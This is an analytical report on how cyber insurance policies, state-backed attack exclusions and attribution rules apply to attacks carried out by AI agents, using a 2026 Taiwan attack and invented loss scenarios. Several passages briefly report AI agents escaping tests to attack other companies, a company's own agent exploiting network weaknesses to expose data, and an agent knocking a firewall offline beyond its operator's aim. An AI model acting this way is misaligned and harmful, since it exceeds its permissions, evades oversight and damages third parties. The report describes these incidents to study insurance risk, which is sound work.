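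The closest guidance comes from cases about older kinds of computer fraud, though they involved crime insurance, not modern cyber policies. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Medidata, a software company that had lost about $4.8 million to thieves who sent emails disguised as messages from its president. The insurer argued that nobody had hacked Medidata's computers. The court held that the policy covered the loss because the thieves had used computer code to change how the email system displayed the sender. It focused on what the fraud had done to the computer system, an approach that could help victims of AI agents.

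A 2015 decision by New York's highest court is less helpful to policyholders. Universal American, a health insurer, had lost more than $18 million to fraudulent claims entered into its computer system. The court held that its policy covered unauthorised access to the system, but not false information entered by people with permission to use it. That distinction would matter little to a company attacked, as the Taiwanese agencies were, by intruders without permission, but it could matter a great deal to one whose own AI agent caused the loss.

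### When a company's own agent causes the loss

The press has often treated harm from a company's own AI agents and attacks by someone else's as the same problem, although a company that controls its own agents perfectly can still be attacked by another party's. After the Hugging Face breach, Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, reported a broker's advice to govern internal agents "like a privileged employee". She linked that advice to an earlier Insurance Business article, *Urgent spy services alert puts clients on notice*, which she cited for the concern that AI attackers may not meet the definition of a hacker.

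Garlick also quoted Philip James, a colleague of Johnson's, who expects insurers to cover supervised AI more readily than fully autonomous AI. That distinction makes sense for AI that the policyholder runs, since the insurer can ask about supervision before selling the policy. It would make little sense for an outside attack, because the victim can't control how closely the attackers supervise their agents.

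Reuters described an example of the harder case on 27 August, in a story republished by Carrier Management (2026) and, the next day, by Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). In the example, a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security weaknesses. The agent exploits one, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a loss, but there is no conventional hacker, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised.

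Morgan Lewis considers the same example and says the policy may still pay if the agent causes a recognised event such as a data breach. A loss is harder to claim under a cyber policy if the agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. If a purchasing agent orders ten times as much stock as the company needs, for example, the company might have to claim on other insurance, such as cover for professional errors, or bear the cost itself.

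The table shows how three kinds of policy wording would apply to the situations, assuming the loss is of a covered type and no exclusion applies. These answers are estimates, since no court has tested them.

| What the policy requires | Outsiders aim agents at the company, as in Taiwan | An outsider's agents attack without orders, as at Hugging Face | The company's own agent misuses its access |
|---|---|---|---|
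| Unauthorised access, whoever gains it | Probably covered | Probably covered | Depends on whether the agent exceeded its permissions |
| Unauthorised access by a person | Probably covered, because people launched the agents | Open to serious dispute | Probably not covered |
| Exposure of personal data, whatever the cause | Covered if data leaked | Covered if data leaked | Probably covered if data leaked |

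Morgan Lewis advises companies to check whether their cover depends on an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised credentials. It also recommends keeping records of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals. Joani Green of the security consultancy S-RM warns in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) that traditional logs may not be enough to reconstruct what an AI system did. Keeping such records is most useful for a company's own agents, because the company can decide in advance what they record.

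### What insurers said about AI

Reuters reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. It tied the reviews to incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. The story does not mention Taiwan, so it is poor evidence of how insurers reacted to the July attack.

Some of the work on wording had started before the attack. On 21 April, Hopkins gave a talk to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. The slides, *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), list the definition of AI and an "absolute exclusion" for AI risks among the topics.

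Reuters found that most insurers were clarifying existing policy language rather than adding exclusions. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, called AI a "risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". She said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy still covers the losses. Her reading helps companies attacked by AI agents, because such attacks can have entirely conventional results, as the one in Taiwan did.

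Beazley's spokesperson told Reuters that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that the insurer was developing new cover. Ryan Kratz, who runs MSIG USA's North American cyber business, said insurers would need to keep reviewing their policy wording as AI became able to find weaknesses and carry out attacks on its own. Of the insurers quoted in the story, he spoke most directly about attackers using AI.

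Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise the importance of a product that continues to cover such events. Jenny Soubra of Verisk, a company that supplies data and standard wordings to insurers, said there had been some discussion of targeted exclusions. One would exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once. Another would exclude losses from agents that work as designed but make costly decisions, which some insurers may not regard as cyber events. Neither is aimed at an ordinary break-in that uses AI.

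Other insurers have taken a similar line to QBE's. Chubb tells risk managers that AI amplifies existing exposures, but also warns that unclear wording could affect claims. Snape (2026) reported in *You can’t really separate them* that the head of cyber at the insurer HSB argued in October for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber cover. These statements don't bind an insurer as a policy does, but they suggest that a major insurer would face some embarrassment if it refused a claim only because the intruder was software.

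QBE and Beazley have nevertheless limited their cover for some AI losses. Assured's *FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* (April 2026) discussed a Financial Times report that both were introducing lower caps for certain risks, including "LLMjacking", in which someone uses a company's AI account without permission. Hinton's *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (2026) describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that runs on stolen access keys. The buyer enters the keys, sets a budget and gives the agent a list of targets, and the owner of the keys is billed for the use.

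One attack could therefore lead to two different claims. The company the agents broke into would claim for the intrusion, while the company whose AI account they used would claim for the bill. The LLMjacking cap would apply only to the bill.

### What RAND found in the filings

The best evidence on policy wording comes from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, which the research organisation RAND published on 16 September. They examined documents that insurers had filed through SERFF, the electronic system that US state regulators use to review policy forms and prices. They also studied databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. The study covers AI losses in every type of insurance, and only a small part of it concerns attacks by AI agents.

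*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them, and those that do neither. It says the third group is the largest but gives no count for any of the three. RAND found the insurers with exclusions directly in the filings and inferred the third group by elimination. The same insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy.

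In January 2026 ISO, Verisk's standard-forms business, introduced optional exclusions for injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. The exclusions are for general liability insurance, which covers claims such as injuries to customers but not usually hacking, so they are less of a threat to hacking victims than they may seem. More than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies use ISO forms of some kind, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions.

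Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use. The figure covers property and casualty insurers as a whole, although Phillips treats it as a problem for cyber insurance. Hinton has reported that AI exclusions are spreading faster outside cyber policies than within them, and Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks. Artzt and deVadoss warn that companies harmed by outside attacks may be uninsured, but the exclusions they cite are mostly in types of insurance other than cyber.

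The insurer Berkley filed a very broad exclusion for some specialist policies that applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, among many other things. If a cyber insurer used similar language and applied it to anyone's use of AI, including an attacker's, the policy would no longer cover an attack like the one on Taiwan. Phillips makes the related point that an insurer could deny claims just because an AI tool was involved. None of these accounts identifies a cyber policy that an insurer has used in this way.

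RAND concluded that a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI-run attack, but that a dispute is more likely. That seems right, though the risk varies widely with the policy's wording and the kind of incident. The omission hardly matters to the victim of an outside attack if the policy covers any unauthorised access, but if it covers only access by a person, the claim depends on an old definition written without AI in mind. The problem is worst when the incident involves a company's own AI agents, because the policy may not describe such an event at all.

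Estimates of the overall problem differ partly because people count different things. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, found that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure was in silent cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect fears about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing liability policies already cover much of it. Both could be right, since an insurer may have taken on a large risk without charging for it and its customers may still be able to collect.

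RAND identified the exclusions in filings from the admitted market, where insurers submit their forms to state regulators. This leaves out the surplus lines market, which has fewer such requirements and where insurers also sell a good deal of cyber cover. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a different approach, a report in which the analytics firm CyberCube set out a grid of six types of AI event and eleven types of policy and left all 66 squares blank for insurers to fill in.

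### Policies that expressly cover attacks by AI

More than two years before the attack on Taiwan, the specialist cyber insurer Coalition added an AI endorsement to its surplus lines policies in the United States and to its Canadian policies. The March 2024 endorsement names AI as a possible cause of a security failure or data breach, Gangcuangco reported in *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*. It also covers certain payments that criminals obtain through deepfakes.

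Beazley followed in September 2026 with a "clarifying endorsement" for its cyber product. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that the endorsement expressly addresses AI-related events within existing cover, and Hinton reports that it deals with AI-driven attacks. Beazley linked it to the growing use of AI in the systems its policies already insure, a broader reason than any single attack.

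When an insurer adds a promise to cover AI attacks, someone may argue that its older policies did not cover them. Beazley's use of the word "clarifying" suggests that its older policies did, because a clarification explains cover that already exists. A policyholder without the endorsement could cite Beazley's description in a dispute, although a court would start with the words of the policy.

Some insurance products with "AI" in their names would not help with an attack like Taiwan's. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement is for companies that develop their own AI applications, and it covers risks such as corrupted training data. Munich Re sells cover for models that perform badly or produce false information. A power company worried about an attack like Taiwan's would benefit more from a small change to its cyber policy, such as defining unauthorised access to include access by software, whoever controls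 it. Reed Smith advises policyholders to seek insuring clauses broad enough for AI-driven attacks and to ask for cover for "unattributable events", since an autonomous attack can hide its origin. A company that gets these changes could still lose its cover if the insurer proved that an exclusion for state-backed attacks applied.

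## When a state-backed attack is excluded

The most common of the newer exclusions for state-backed attacks apply only when an attack seriously harms a whole country or forms part of a war. An insurer using one would probably still have to pay for a data theft like the one in Taiwan, even if it could prove that China had ordered it. Stricter clauses exclude every attack by a state, however small, so a claim could depend entirely on whether the attack is attributed to a state.

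### NotPetya and the old war exclusion

The newer clauses exist largely because of NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage. It destroyed more than 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under a property policy. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". The American and British governments had blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

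Merck still won in court. A New Jersey trial court ruled in January 2022 that the exclusion was not meant for cyberattacks, and an appeals court later agreed, according to *Attribution* (2026), an analysis by the American insurance broker Ryan Specialty. The two sides settled on confidential terms in January 2024, days before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. Mondelez said NotPetya had ruined 1,700 servers and about 24,000 laptops, and Zurich relied on an exclusion with almost the same wording, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Mondelez and Zurich also settled, in 2022. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* puts Merck's settlement at $1.4 billion and Mondelez's at $100 million. Those figures are probably the amounts the companies claimed, since Merck's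 terms are confidential.

Ryan Specialty reports that Merck won its case even though two governments had named the attacker. This suggests that attribution was not "the central issue" in the litigation, although Ryan Specialty calls it that. In *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, the law firm Kennedys says it thinks the court was wrong to limit the exclusion to "traditional" warfare, but accepts that the ruling did not depend on a lack of attribution. Both disputes also concerned property insurance. Cyber insurers did not raise their war exclusions over NotPetya, according to the broker Brown & Brown's *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*.

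### What Lloyd's required

Lloyd's of London is a market in which many separate insurers, called syndicates, sell cover under common rules. In August 2022, Lloyd's told them in bulletin Y5381 to put an exclusion for state-backed attacks in every standalone cyber policy from March 2023. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) lists the minimum requirements. Outside a war, a policy only had to exclude attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It also had to make clear whether it covered computers outside the affected country, and set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. The law firm at one point describes this as an exclusion for "any" state-backed attack, which is broader than the requirements it lists.

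Lloyd's was worried about very large losses across many policyholders, not about spying. Turk (2024), the market's chief underwriting officer, acknowledged in a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, that not every state-backed attack could cause such losses. The bulletin sorted the clauses then in use into seven types and banned the loosest.

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) had published four model clauses in November 2021. By early 2023 it had replaced them with eight, made up of four clauses in two versions each:

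- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (LMA5564) excludes every cyber operation by a state, whatever its effects.
- *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (LMA5565) excludes operations that seriously harm a state and sets separate limits on cover for all others.
- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (LMA5566) excludes the seriously harmful operations but sets no special limits for the rest.
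- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (LMA5567) is like No. 3, except that it preserves cover for computers outside the harmed country.

All four also exclude losses from war. The A version of each has a clause on attribution and the B version does not.

### What American insurers use

American insurers don't have to follow Lloyd's rules unless they sell through that market, but many have adopted similar language. Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained* says that cyber insurers are largely following the LMA's approach, though some treat a declaration of war as relevant. Some reinsurers also insist on suitable exclusions, which puts pressure on insurers outside Lloyd's.

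The LMA's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists wordings that the association has checked against Lloyd's requirements. They include American forms from Chubb and Zurich, as well as wordings from AIG, Beazley and AXA XL. Most follow the pattern of No. 4. Chubb's is a different type that defines serious harm partly by whether a state responds with force. Nobody has reported a forceful response to the Taiwan attack, so this type of exclusion would be very hard to apply to a similar attack.

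Brown & Brown describes an older type of clause, now disappearing, that has a broad war exclusion but restores cover for "cyberterrorism". Whether an attack counts as cyberterrorism can depend on the attacker's motive and ties to a hostile country, so an attack by an unidentified operator would be hard to classify. Simmons & Simmons reports that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a war exclusion from before the Second World War. A company with such a policy could cite the Merck ruling, at least in an American court, but the law firm thinks an English court might well decide differently.

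None of these sources counts how many American policies contain each clause. The register shows which wordings exist, not how often insurers use them.

### Whether copying data counts

The July agents mainly copied records, which the LMA's clauses did not always treat as an attack. The original 2021 text of the LMA's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* defined a "cyber operation" as using a computer to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information. Someone who only copied files would arguably have done none of these things. The 2023 definition adds "copy" and "remove", so it clearly covers theft by a state.

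Some American forms kept the older list. Houston Casualty Company's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2024) does not mention copying, so the insurer would have trouble applying the peacetime exclusion to theft alone. Beazley's *War and Cyber War Exclusion* (2023), also an American form, refers instead to "any harmful act" that someone conducts using a computer system, which probably includes stealing personnel records.

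Software chose most of the steps, but that makes no difference to these definitions. The LMA's clauses refer to a state's "use of a computer system", and an officer who launches an AI agent is using one. A policy's old definition of a hacker could therefore make it unclear whether AI attacks are covered, while its exclusion clearly applies to state-backed ones.

### Acting for a state

The operation must also be "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state". The 2021 text was a little broader and covered anyone acting "on behalf of" a state. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023) noted that the new wording seems to leave out patriotic hacker groups. It would probably also leave out a contractor who broke in without instructions and looked for a buyer afterwards.

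A court interpreting a policy might count looser supervision as "control" than the International Court of Justice would. No court appears to have ruled on this part of the new clauses.

### How much harm is enough

No. 2, No. 3 and No. 4 exclude a peacetime operation only if it turns a country into an "impacted state". This means the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on the country's security or defence, or on its functioning, by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities.

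Theft alone could hardly meet the first part of this test, because essential services keep running when someone copies their files. The second part doesn't require disruption, so a serious enough theft could meet it. Stealing a country's war plans or a list of its intelligence officers might qualify. Stealing the personnel records from Taiwan almost certainly would not, unless they held something far more sensitive than anyone has reported.

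Simmons & Simmons says the threshold is high and untested. It isn't clear how long the harm must last, or whether the exclusion would still apply if a government restored its security within a day. Some insurers have raised the threshold further. Under the Houston Casualty form, an attack "solely impacting the Insured" cannot create an impacted state, and the LMA's register records the same feature in several AIG and Zurich wordings.

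An insurer might try to meet the threshold by adding together the harm from several attacks. Beazley's form treats a "series of related, repeated or continuing harmful acts" as one event. If a state sent the same agents against 300 energy companies, an insurer might count the harm from the whole campaign against the claim of a company that lost only its staff records. The LMA clauses don't specify whether such a campaign is one cyber operation or 300.

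The harm threshold does not apply to attacks that form part of a war, and the LMA's 2023 clauses also exclude operations in "the immediate preparation for a war". American officials have said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon broke into infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a conflict. If a war over Taiwan followed within days of such an intrusion, an insurer could argue that even a theft was preparation for it. It would be hard to call a break-in months earlier "immediate" preparation. The Beazley and Houston Casualty forms don't contain the "immediate preparation" wording.

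### Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state

The LMA clauses define "state" as "sovereign state". If Taiwan isn't one for the purposes of the contract, it can't become an impacted state, and an attack could shut down the island's whole power grid without triggering the peacetime exclusion in No. 2, No. 3 or No. 4. The Houston Casualty form goes further, because its definition of a cyber operation requires the target to be a computer "of or in another sovereign state".

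A court might well avoid that result. In 1956 an English judge held that the authorities on Taiwan were a "government" under a shipping contract, although Britain did not recognise them. The American law on unofficial relations with Taiwan also provides that references to foreign states in US laws include Taiwan. Both suggest that judges would consider how Taiwan is governed as well as who recognises it, but neither settles what "sovereign state" means in a private contract.

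The policyholder, too, could reasonably argue that an insurer that wanted to include places with disputed status could have written that into the clause. The Houston Casualty form defines war to include conflict between sovereign states "fully or partially recognized", but it doesn't repeat those words for cyber operations. An insurer would reply that the phrase shows a partly recognised state can still be sovereign.

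A policyholder that persuaded a court that Taiwan was part of China would probably still lose a claim arising from a shooting war, because the LMA definition of war also includes armed conflict in a civil war. Since China is clearly a sovereign state, the argument would also make little difference under No. 1, which excludes any operation by a state, whether or not the victim's country is one.

### The attribution clause

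The insurer has to prove that a state was responsible, and the attribution clause affects what evidence it can use and how soon it has to pay.

The 2021 text favored insurers. The "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing an attack was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on its own "objectively reasonable" inference and did not have to pay any loss. If the government took too long, or would not or could not decide, the insurer had to prove the state's involvement with other evidence. Insurance Journal called these the most controversial provisions of the original clauses.

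Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) largely kept this arrangement. If the impacted state has not attributed the attack, the insurer may draw a reasonable inference about who was responsible from the evidence it has. The insurer must still prove its case if the government takes unreasonably long or never decides.

The 2023 A version is fairer to policyholders. The insurer and the policyholder must both consider the "objectively reasonable evidence" available to them. This "may include" an official attribution by the government of the country where the computers are, but an attribution is neither necessary nor conclusive. The A version removes the insurer's right to withhold payment while the government decides who was responsible, and it expressly leaves the burden of proof with the insurer.

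B versions, such as the LMA's second *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), have no attribution clause. The insurer would still have to prove attribution under the court's ordinary rules of evidence, which in an American or English civil case usually require it to show that a state was more likely than not responsible. Lloyd's syndicates that use a B version must explain to the market how they expect to deal with attribution.

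Ryan Specialty warns that ambiguity about attribution has not historically favoured policyholders in large claims. Merck's victory is an important counterexample. Its insurers lost because their exclusion did not clearly cover what had happened. Vague wording may still hurt a policyholder that has to fund years of litigation before winning.

Some insurers have written their own rules. Ryan Specialty describes policies that apply the exclusion only after a listed authority, such as the FBI or an intelligence agency of a G7 country, has formally attributed the attack. Other policies let the insurer decide who was responsible. Ryan Specialty's example is a March 2026 attack on an American medical device maker, which Lockton identifies as Stryker. The attackers remotely wiped many of the company's devices. A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department stated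 in court filings that Iran's intelligence ministry had carried out the attack. By July, CISA had still not formally attributed it.

An insurer with discretion could probably rely on those court filings. An insurer whose policy required a statement from a particular agency might not be able to, so two companies with the same loss could get different coverage decisions. Ryan Specialty reasonably objects that governments may speak or stay silent for diplomatic reasons unrelated to insurance.

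### What Taiwan's statement would prove

MODA said the attackers were overseas but did not name a country. Its statement would not count as attribution under any of these clauses, because it does not link the attack to a state or to anyone acting for one.

Under the 2021 text, if Taiwan counts as a state, an insurer could have treated the matter as pending and withheld payment, though it is unclear for how long. The United States took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, so a court might not consider five months of silence from Taiwan's government unreasonable. Under the A version, the insurer would have no such right to wait, and MODA's statement would be one modest piece of evidence among others.

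The remaining evidence would probably not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert persuaded a court that there was an 80 percent chance that the operator worked from mainland China and, if so, a 55 percent chance that a state directed the operation. The chance that the Chinese state directed it from the mainland would be 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 percent. That is less than even, so the insurer would fail despite having shown that a Chinese operator was likely. The public evidence that the operator worked from the mainland is much stronger than the evidence that a state directed the operation.

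Taiwan's government may know more than it has announced, but the A version refers to evidence "available" to the insurer and the policyholder. An insurer could make little use of a classified report that it could not see or show to a court.

### Three cases at an American energy company

In the following example, the same tool attacks an American energy company whose computers are all in the United States. The company's policy has a $10 million limit, a $500,000 retention and LMA clause No. 1, No. 2 or No. 4. If it has No. 2, the cover for lesser state attacks has a limit of $1 million. The figures are invented.

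In the first case, the agents copy staff records and some engineering documents, and the response costs $3 million. In the second, they disable the company's scheduling and billing systems for a week, which costs $6 million, but customers hardly notice. In the third, they cause a power failure across several American states, and the company loses $25 million.

The table gives the most likely payment in each case. "No attribution" means that the US government has not blamed a state and the insurer cannot prove with other evidence that one was responsible.

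| Loss | US public attribution | Insurer pays under No. 1 | Insurer pays under No. 2 | Insurer pays under No. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, $3 million | No attribution | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Data theft, $3 million | Blames a state | Nothing | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Outage at the company, $6 million | No attribution | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
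| Outage at the company, $6 million | Blames a state | Nothing | $1 million | $5.5 million |
| Regional power failure, $25 million | No attribution | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Regional power failure, $25 million | Blames a state | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

American attribution of the theft would not change the outcome under No. 4. It would help the insurer prove that a cyber operation took place, but the insurer would still have to show major harm to the security or defence of the United States. Stolen staff records would not meet that test. Detailed plans of the controls at many power stations might come closer, particularly if the same attackers had taken them from dozens of companies.

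The outage is a hard case because many people can depend on a single company. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Criminals carried out that attack, so these exclusions would probably not have applied. If a state had done it, an insurer could have argued that the shortage harmed the functioning of the country. Even under the Houston Casualty form, lawyers could dispute whether an attack on one company's computers "solely" affected that company when it also affected millions of drivers.

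Under No. 4, attribution matters most for the regional power failure, since an attribution by Washington could cost the company its whole $10 million. The amount of harm would also be open to dispute. "State" here means a sovereign state, so serious harm to Ohio would count only if it also seriously harmed the functioning of the United States. An outage like the one caused by the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, which cut off roughly 225,000 customers for a few hours, would be a weak basis for the exclusion. The accidental blackout of 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and a similar failure caused by a state would very probably qualify. The table is based on a failure closer in scale to the 2003 blackout.

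The location of the company's computers would also matter. If some were in Canada and only the United States was an impacted state, No. 4 would still cover losses on the Canadian computers, but No. 3 would not. Reed Smith warned policyholders in 2025 that the origin of an autonomous attack may be almost impossible to identify when a policy has territorial limits. Under No. 4, however, the geographical exception depends on where the victim's computers are, not where the attack began.

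Businesses that lost power would face a separate obstacle, because many cyber policies exclude failures of public infrastructure regardless of who caused them. According to the LMA's register, one such exclusion, from the broker Marsh, does not apply to infrastructure under the policyholder's own control. The energy company might therefore avoid this exclusion, but its customers could not.

Some companies can buy separate cover for the losses that these clauses exclude. Recamara (2026), in *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*, reported on one such product on 2 July, too early to be a response to the Taiwan attack. Lloyd's had encouraged separate products by requiring syndicates, from January 2025, to use a clear and distinct promise when covering cyberattacks in a conventional war.

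### Whether attribution is the main problem

Sellers called the gap between strong suspicion and formal attribution "the first problem for insurers" after the Taiwan attack. He was right about policies that exclude all state-backed attacks, or that cap what they pay for lesser ones. Under the more common clauses, the harm test would decide a claim for a theft or a modest outage without anyone having to identify the attacker.

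The lack of attribution also hurts insurers more than policyholders legally, because insurers must prove that the exclusion applies. Kennedys considers a lack of attribution "a weaker argument than many contend", but it was commenting on NotPetya, for which several governments had published a conclusion about who was responsible. An insurer relying on the public evidence about Taiwan would have a much weaker case.

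Policyholders suffer mainly from delay. Simmons & Simmons expects some insurers to pay the first costs of responding to an attack while reserving the right to contest cover later. Investigators can then start work, but a company with damaged systems might wait months to learn whether the insurer will replace its lost income. A test based on harm to the country can shorten the wait, because it is usually clear within days that a theft has not stopped a country from functioning.

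An American indictment that month charged 17 hackers with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards over intrusions into businesses. Unlike in Taiwan, a government had named those it held responsible. According to the summary of *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026), cyber policies should probably cover the intrusions. If so, official attribution does not by itself defeat a claim for an ordinary commercial intrusion.

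Rosanes saw problems with delayed attribution and with "non-concurrent" exclusions, which differ between policies that are supposed to work together. Large companies often buy cover in layers, with a second insurer paying once the first has reached its limit. Suppose the energy company had a second policy for another $10 million, and a state's theft cost it $15 million. If the first policy used No. 4 and the second used No. 1, the first insurer would pay its $10 million, but the second would owe nothing towards the remaining $5 million, the only part of the claim that depended on attribution. A company can avoid this mismatch by getting its insurers to agree to the same clause before an attack.

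### The attacks on American water utilities

The same argument was already under way in the United States before the Taiwan attack became public. On 1 August, Michigan reported cyberattacks on nine of its water systems, after similar reports from Minnesota, and the FBI began to investigate. A Michigan official said all the systems were still operating (Casey, 2026, *FBI Investigates Cyberattacks on Water Systems in Michigan and Minnesota*).

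Snape (2026), in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance’s war exclusion debate*, described the attacks as a test of how these exclusions apply to small utilities. Sellers later cited a lawyer's view that cover can depend on whether investigators trace an attack to a state-backed group. That is a fair warning for a utility whose policy contains No. 1, because it could lose cover for a minor break-in if its insurer proved that a state was responsible.

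A utility with No. 4 would be in a much stronger position. Water is an essential service under the clause, but attacks on nine systems that kept operating would be very poor evidence of major harm to how the United States functions. Harm to Michigan alone would not count, because Michigan is not a sovereign state. The insurer would probably have to pay, no matter what the FBI concluded, unless the attacks were part of a war or damaged national security in a way officials have not disclosed.

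## What happens when one attack hits many policyholders

Some insurers already limit what they would owe if the same AI agents attacked many of their clients at once. The US government also promises to pay part of insured losses from terrorism once they exceed a set level, but it would almost certainly not pay for a theft like the one in Taiwan, no matter how many American firms the thieves robbed.

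### Why cyber losses can arrive together

In a widespread event, a single cause, such as a flaw in popular software, produces losses at many policyholders. Insurers call the total they could owe from one such event their accumulation. A fire insurer can limit its accumulation by selling policies in many towns. This works badly for cyber insurance, because companies in different towns and industries run the same software. Just three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, according to the *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute.

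Suppose, with invented figures, that two insurers each expect an average of three break-ins a year among their clients. At the first insurer, the break-ins are unrelated. The second expects 1.5 unrelated break-ins a year, plus a 1-in-20 chance that a flaw in a program all its clients use will lead to 30 at once. The first will hardly ever see ten claims in a year, but the second must be able to pay 30 in a week, so it has to hold more capital for the same expected claims. FDD argues that this need for extra capital limits how many cyber policies insurers can sell and keeps premiums high.

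Cheap, reusable agent tools could make the 1-in-20 event more likely. When a serious flaw becomes public, agents can reach many more vulnerable companies than a human team could before those companies install the update. Sellers wrote that the lone operator in Zhuhai directed agents at more than 460 systems and breached 14. Unit 42 credited the confirmed successes to attacks the operator ran by hand, so the case is better evidence of how widely agents can search than of how many companies they can breach.

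Agents can also do more damage than their operator wants. Hinton describes a June intrusion at an Australian energy utility in which an AI knocked a firewall offline while helping a hacker who wanted only access. If agents knocked systems offline at even a few victims of a data theft, total claims could rise sharply, because lost income is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim.

### Why the Taiwan attack is weak evidence of accumulation

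The July agents attacked one government and the organisations around it. The 21 systems they mapped were connected to a single portal, and a private company with 21 linked systems would probably have made one claim. Dream stressed that the operators would have had to adjust the system carefully to its task, which suggests that they could not have used it unchanged against 300 unrelated companies. The seven energy companies are closer to what insurers fear, which is one attack that hits many policyholders, but the agents probably only scanned them.

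The ARTEX attacks of the autumn reached many more organisations, but different groups carried them out over several months, so they look more like a rise in separate claims than one widespread event. An insurer can raise prices each year as claims become more frequent, but it has no time to do so when they all arrive in one week.

Several people in the insurance market expected this pattern before July. The consultant Trevor Jones predicted that claims would become more frequent before they became more severe (Snape, *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*). Snape's article was about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Tom Dryden of the broker McGill and Partners thought AI would mainly turn people who could not hack before into credible hackers (Garlick, 2026, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos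 shifts focus to policy coverage*).

The closest thing to a real test so far came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, put the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion. Insurers could afford the losses, which were about a tenth of the year's global cyber premiums. Global Finance argues that a pervasive attack would most likely be state-sponsored, so standard policies would not cover it. This is too reassuring, because criminals can run the same tools as states.

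### How insurers estimate the total

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how much one event could cost them across many policies, as they do for hurricanes. Modellers start with a hypothetical event, such as ransomware that spreads through an email provider. They work out which clients depend on the provider, estimate each client's loss, apply the limits and retentions in the policies, and add up what the insurer would owe. Repeating this for thousands of simulated years shows roughly how often the total would exceed a given amount.

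The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), published in June, used models of this kind for three events, each of which begins with a technology that the victims share. Two were ransomware attacks, one at an email provider and the other on a computer operating system. In the third, a leading certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, suddenly revoked its certificates.

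If AI agents find a different weakness at each company, the victims may have nothing in common except the attacker. Insurers could then learn little about who was at risk from a list of each client's suppliers. Modellers would need to estimate how many companies the agents could enter before defenders reacted, and they have very little history to base that on.

CyberCube urged modellers in April to start including AI, mostly because it was worried that companies increasingly depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, according to Asia Insurance Post's *Rise of AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* (2026). CyberCube's September framework also separates this risk from attacks that use AI. "Adversarial exploitation", the use of AI as a weapon, is one of its six types of event. Another, "supply chain and dependency failure", includes a compromised AI model or an outage at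 the company that runs it, and could affect every user of that model at once.

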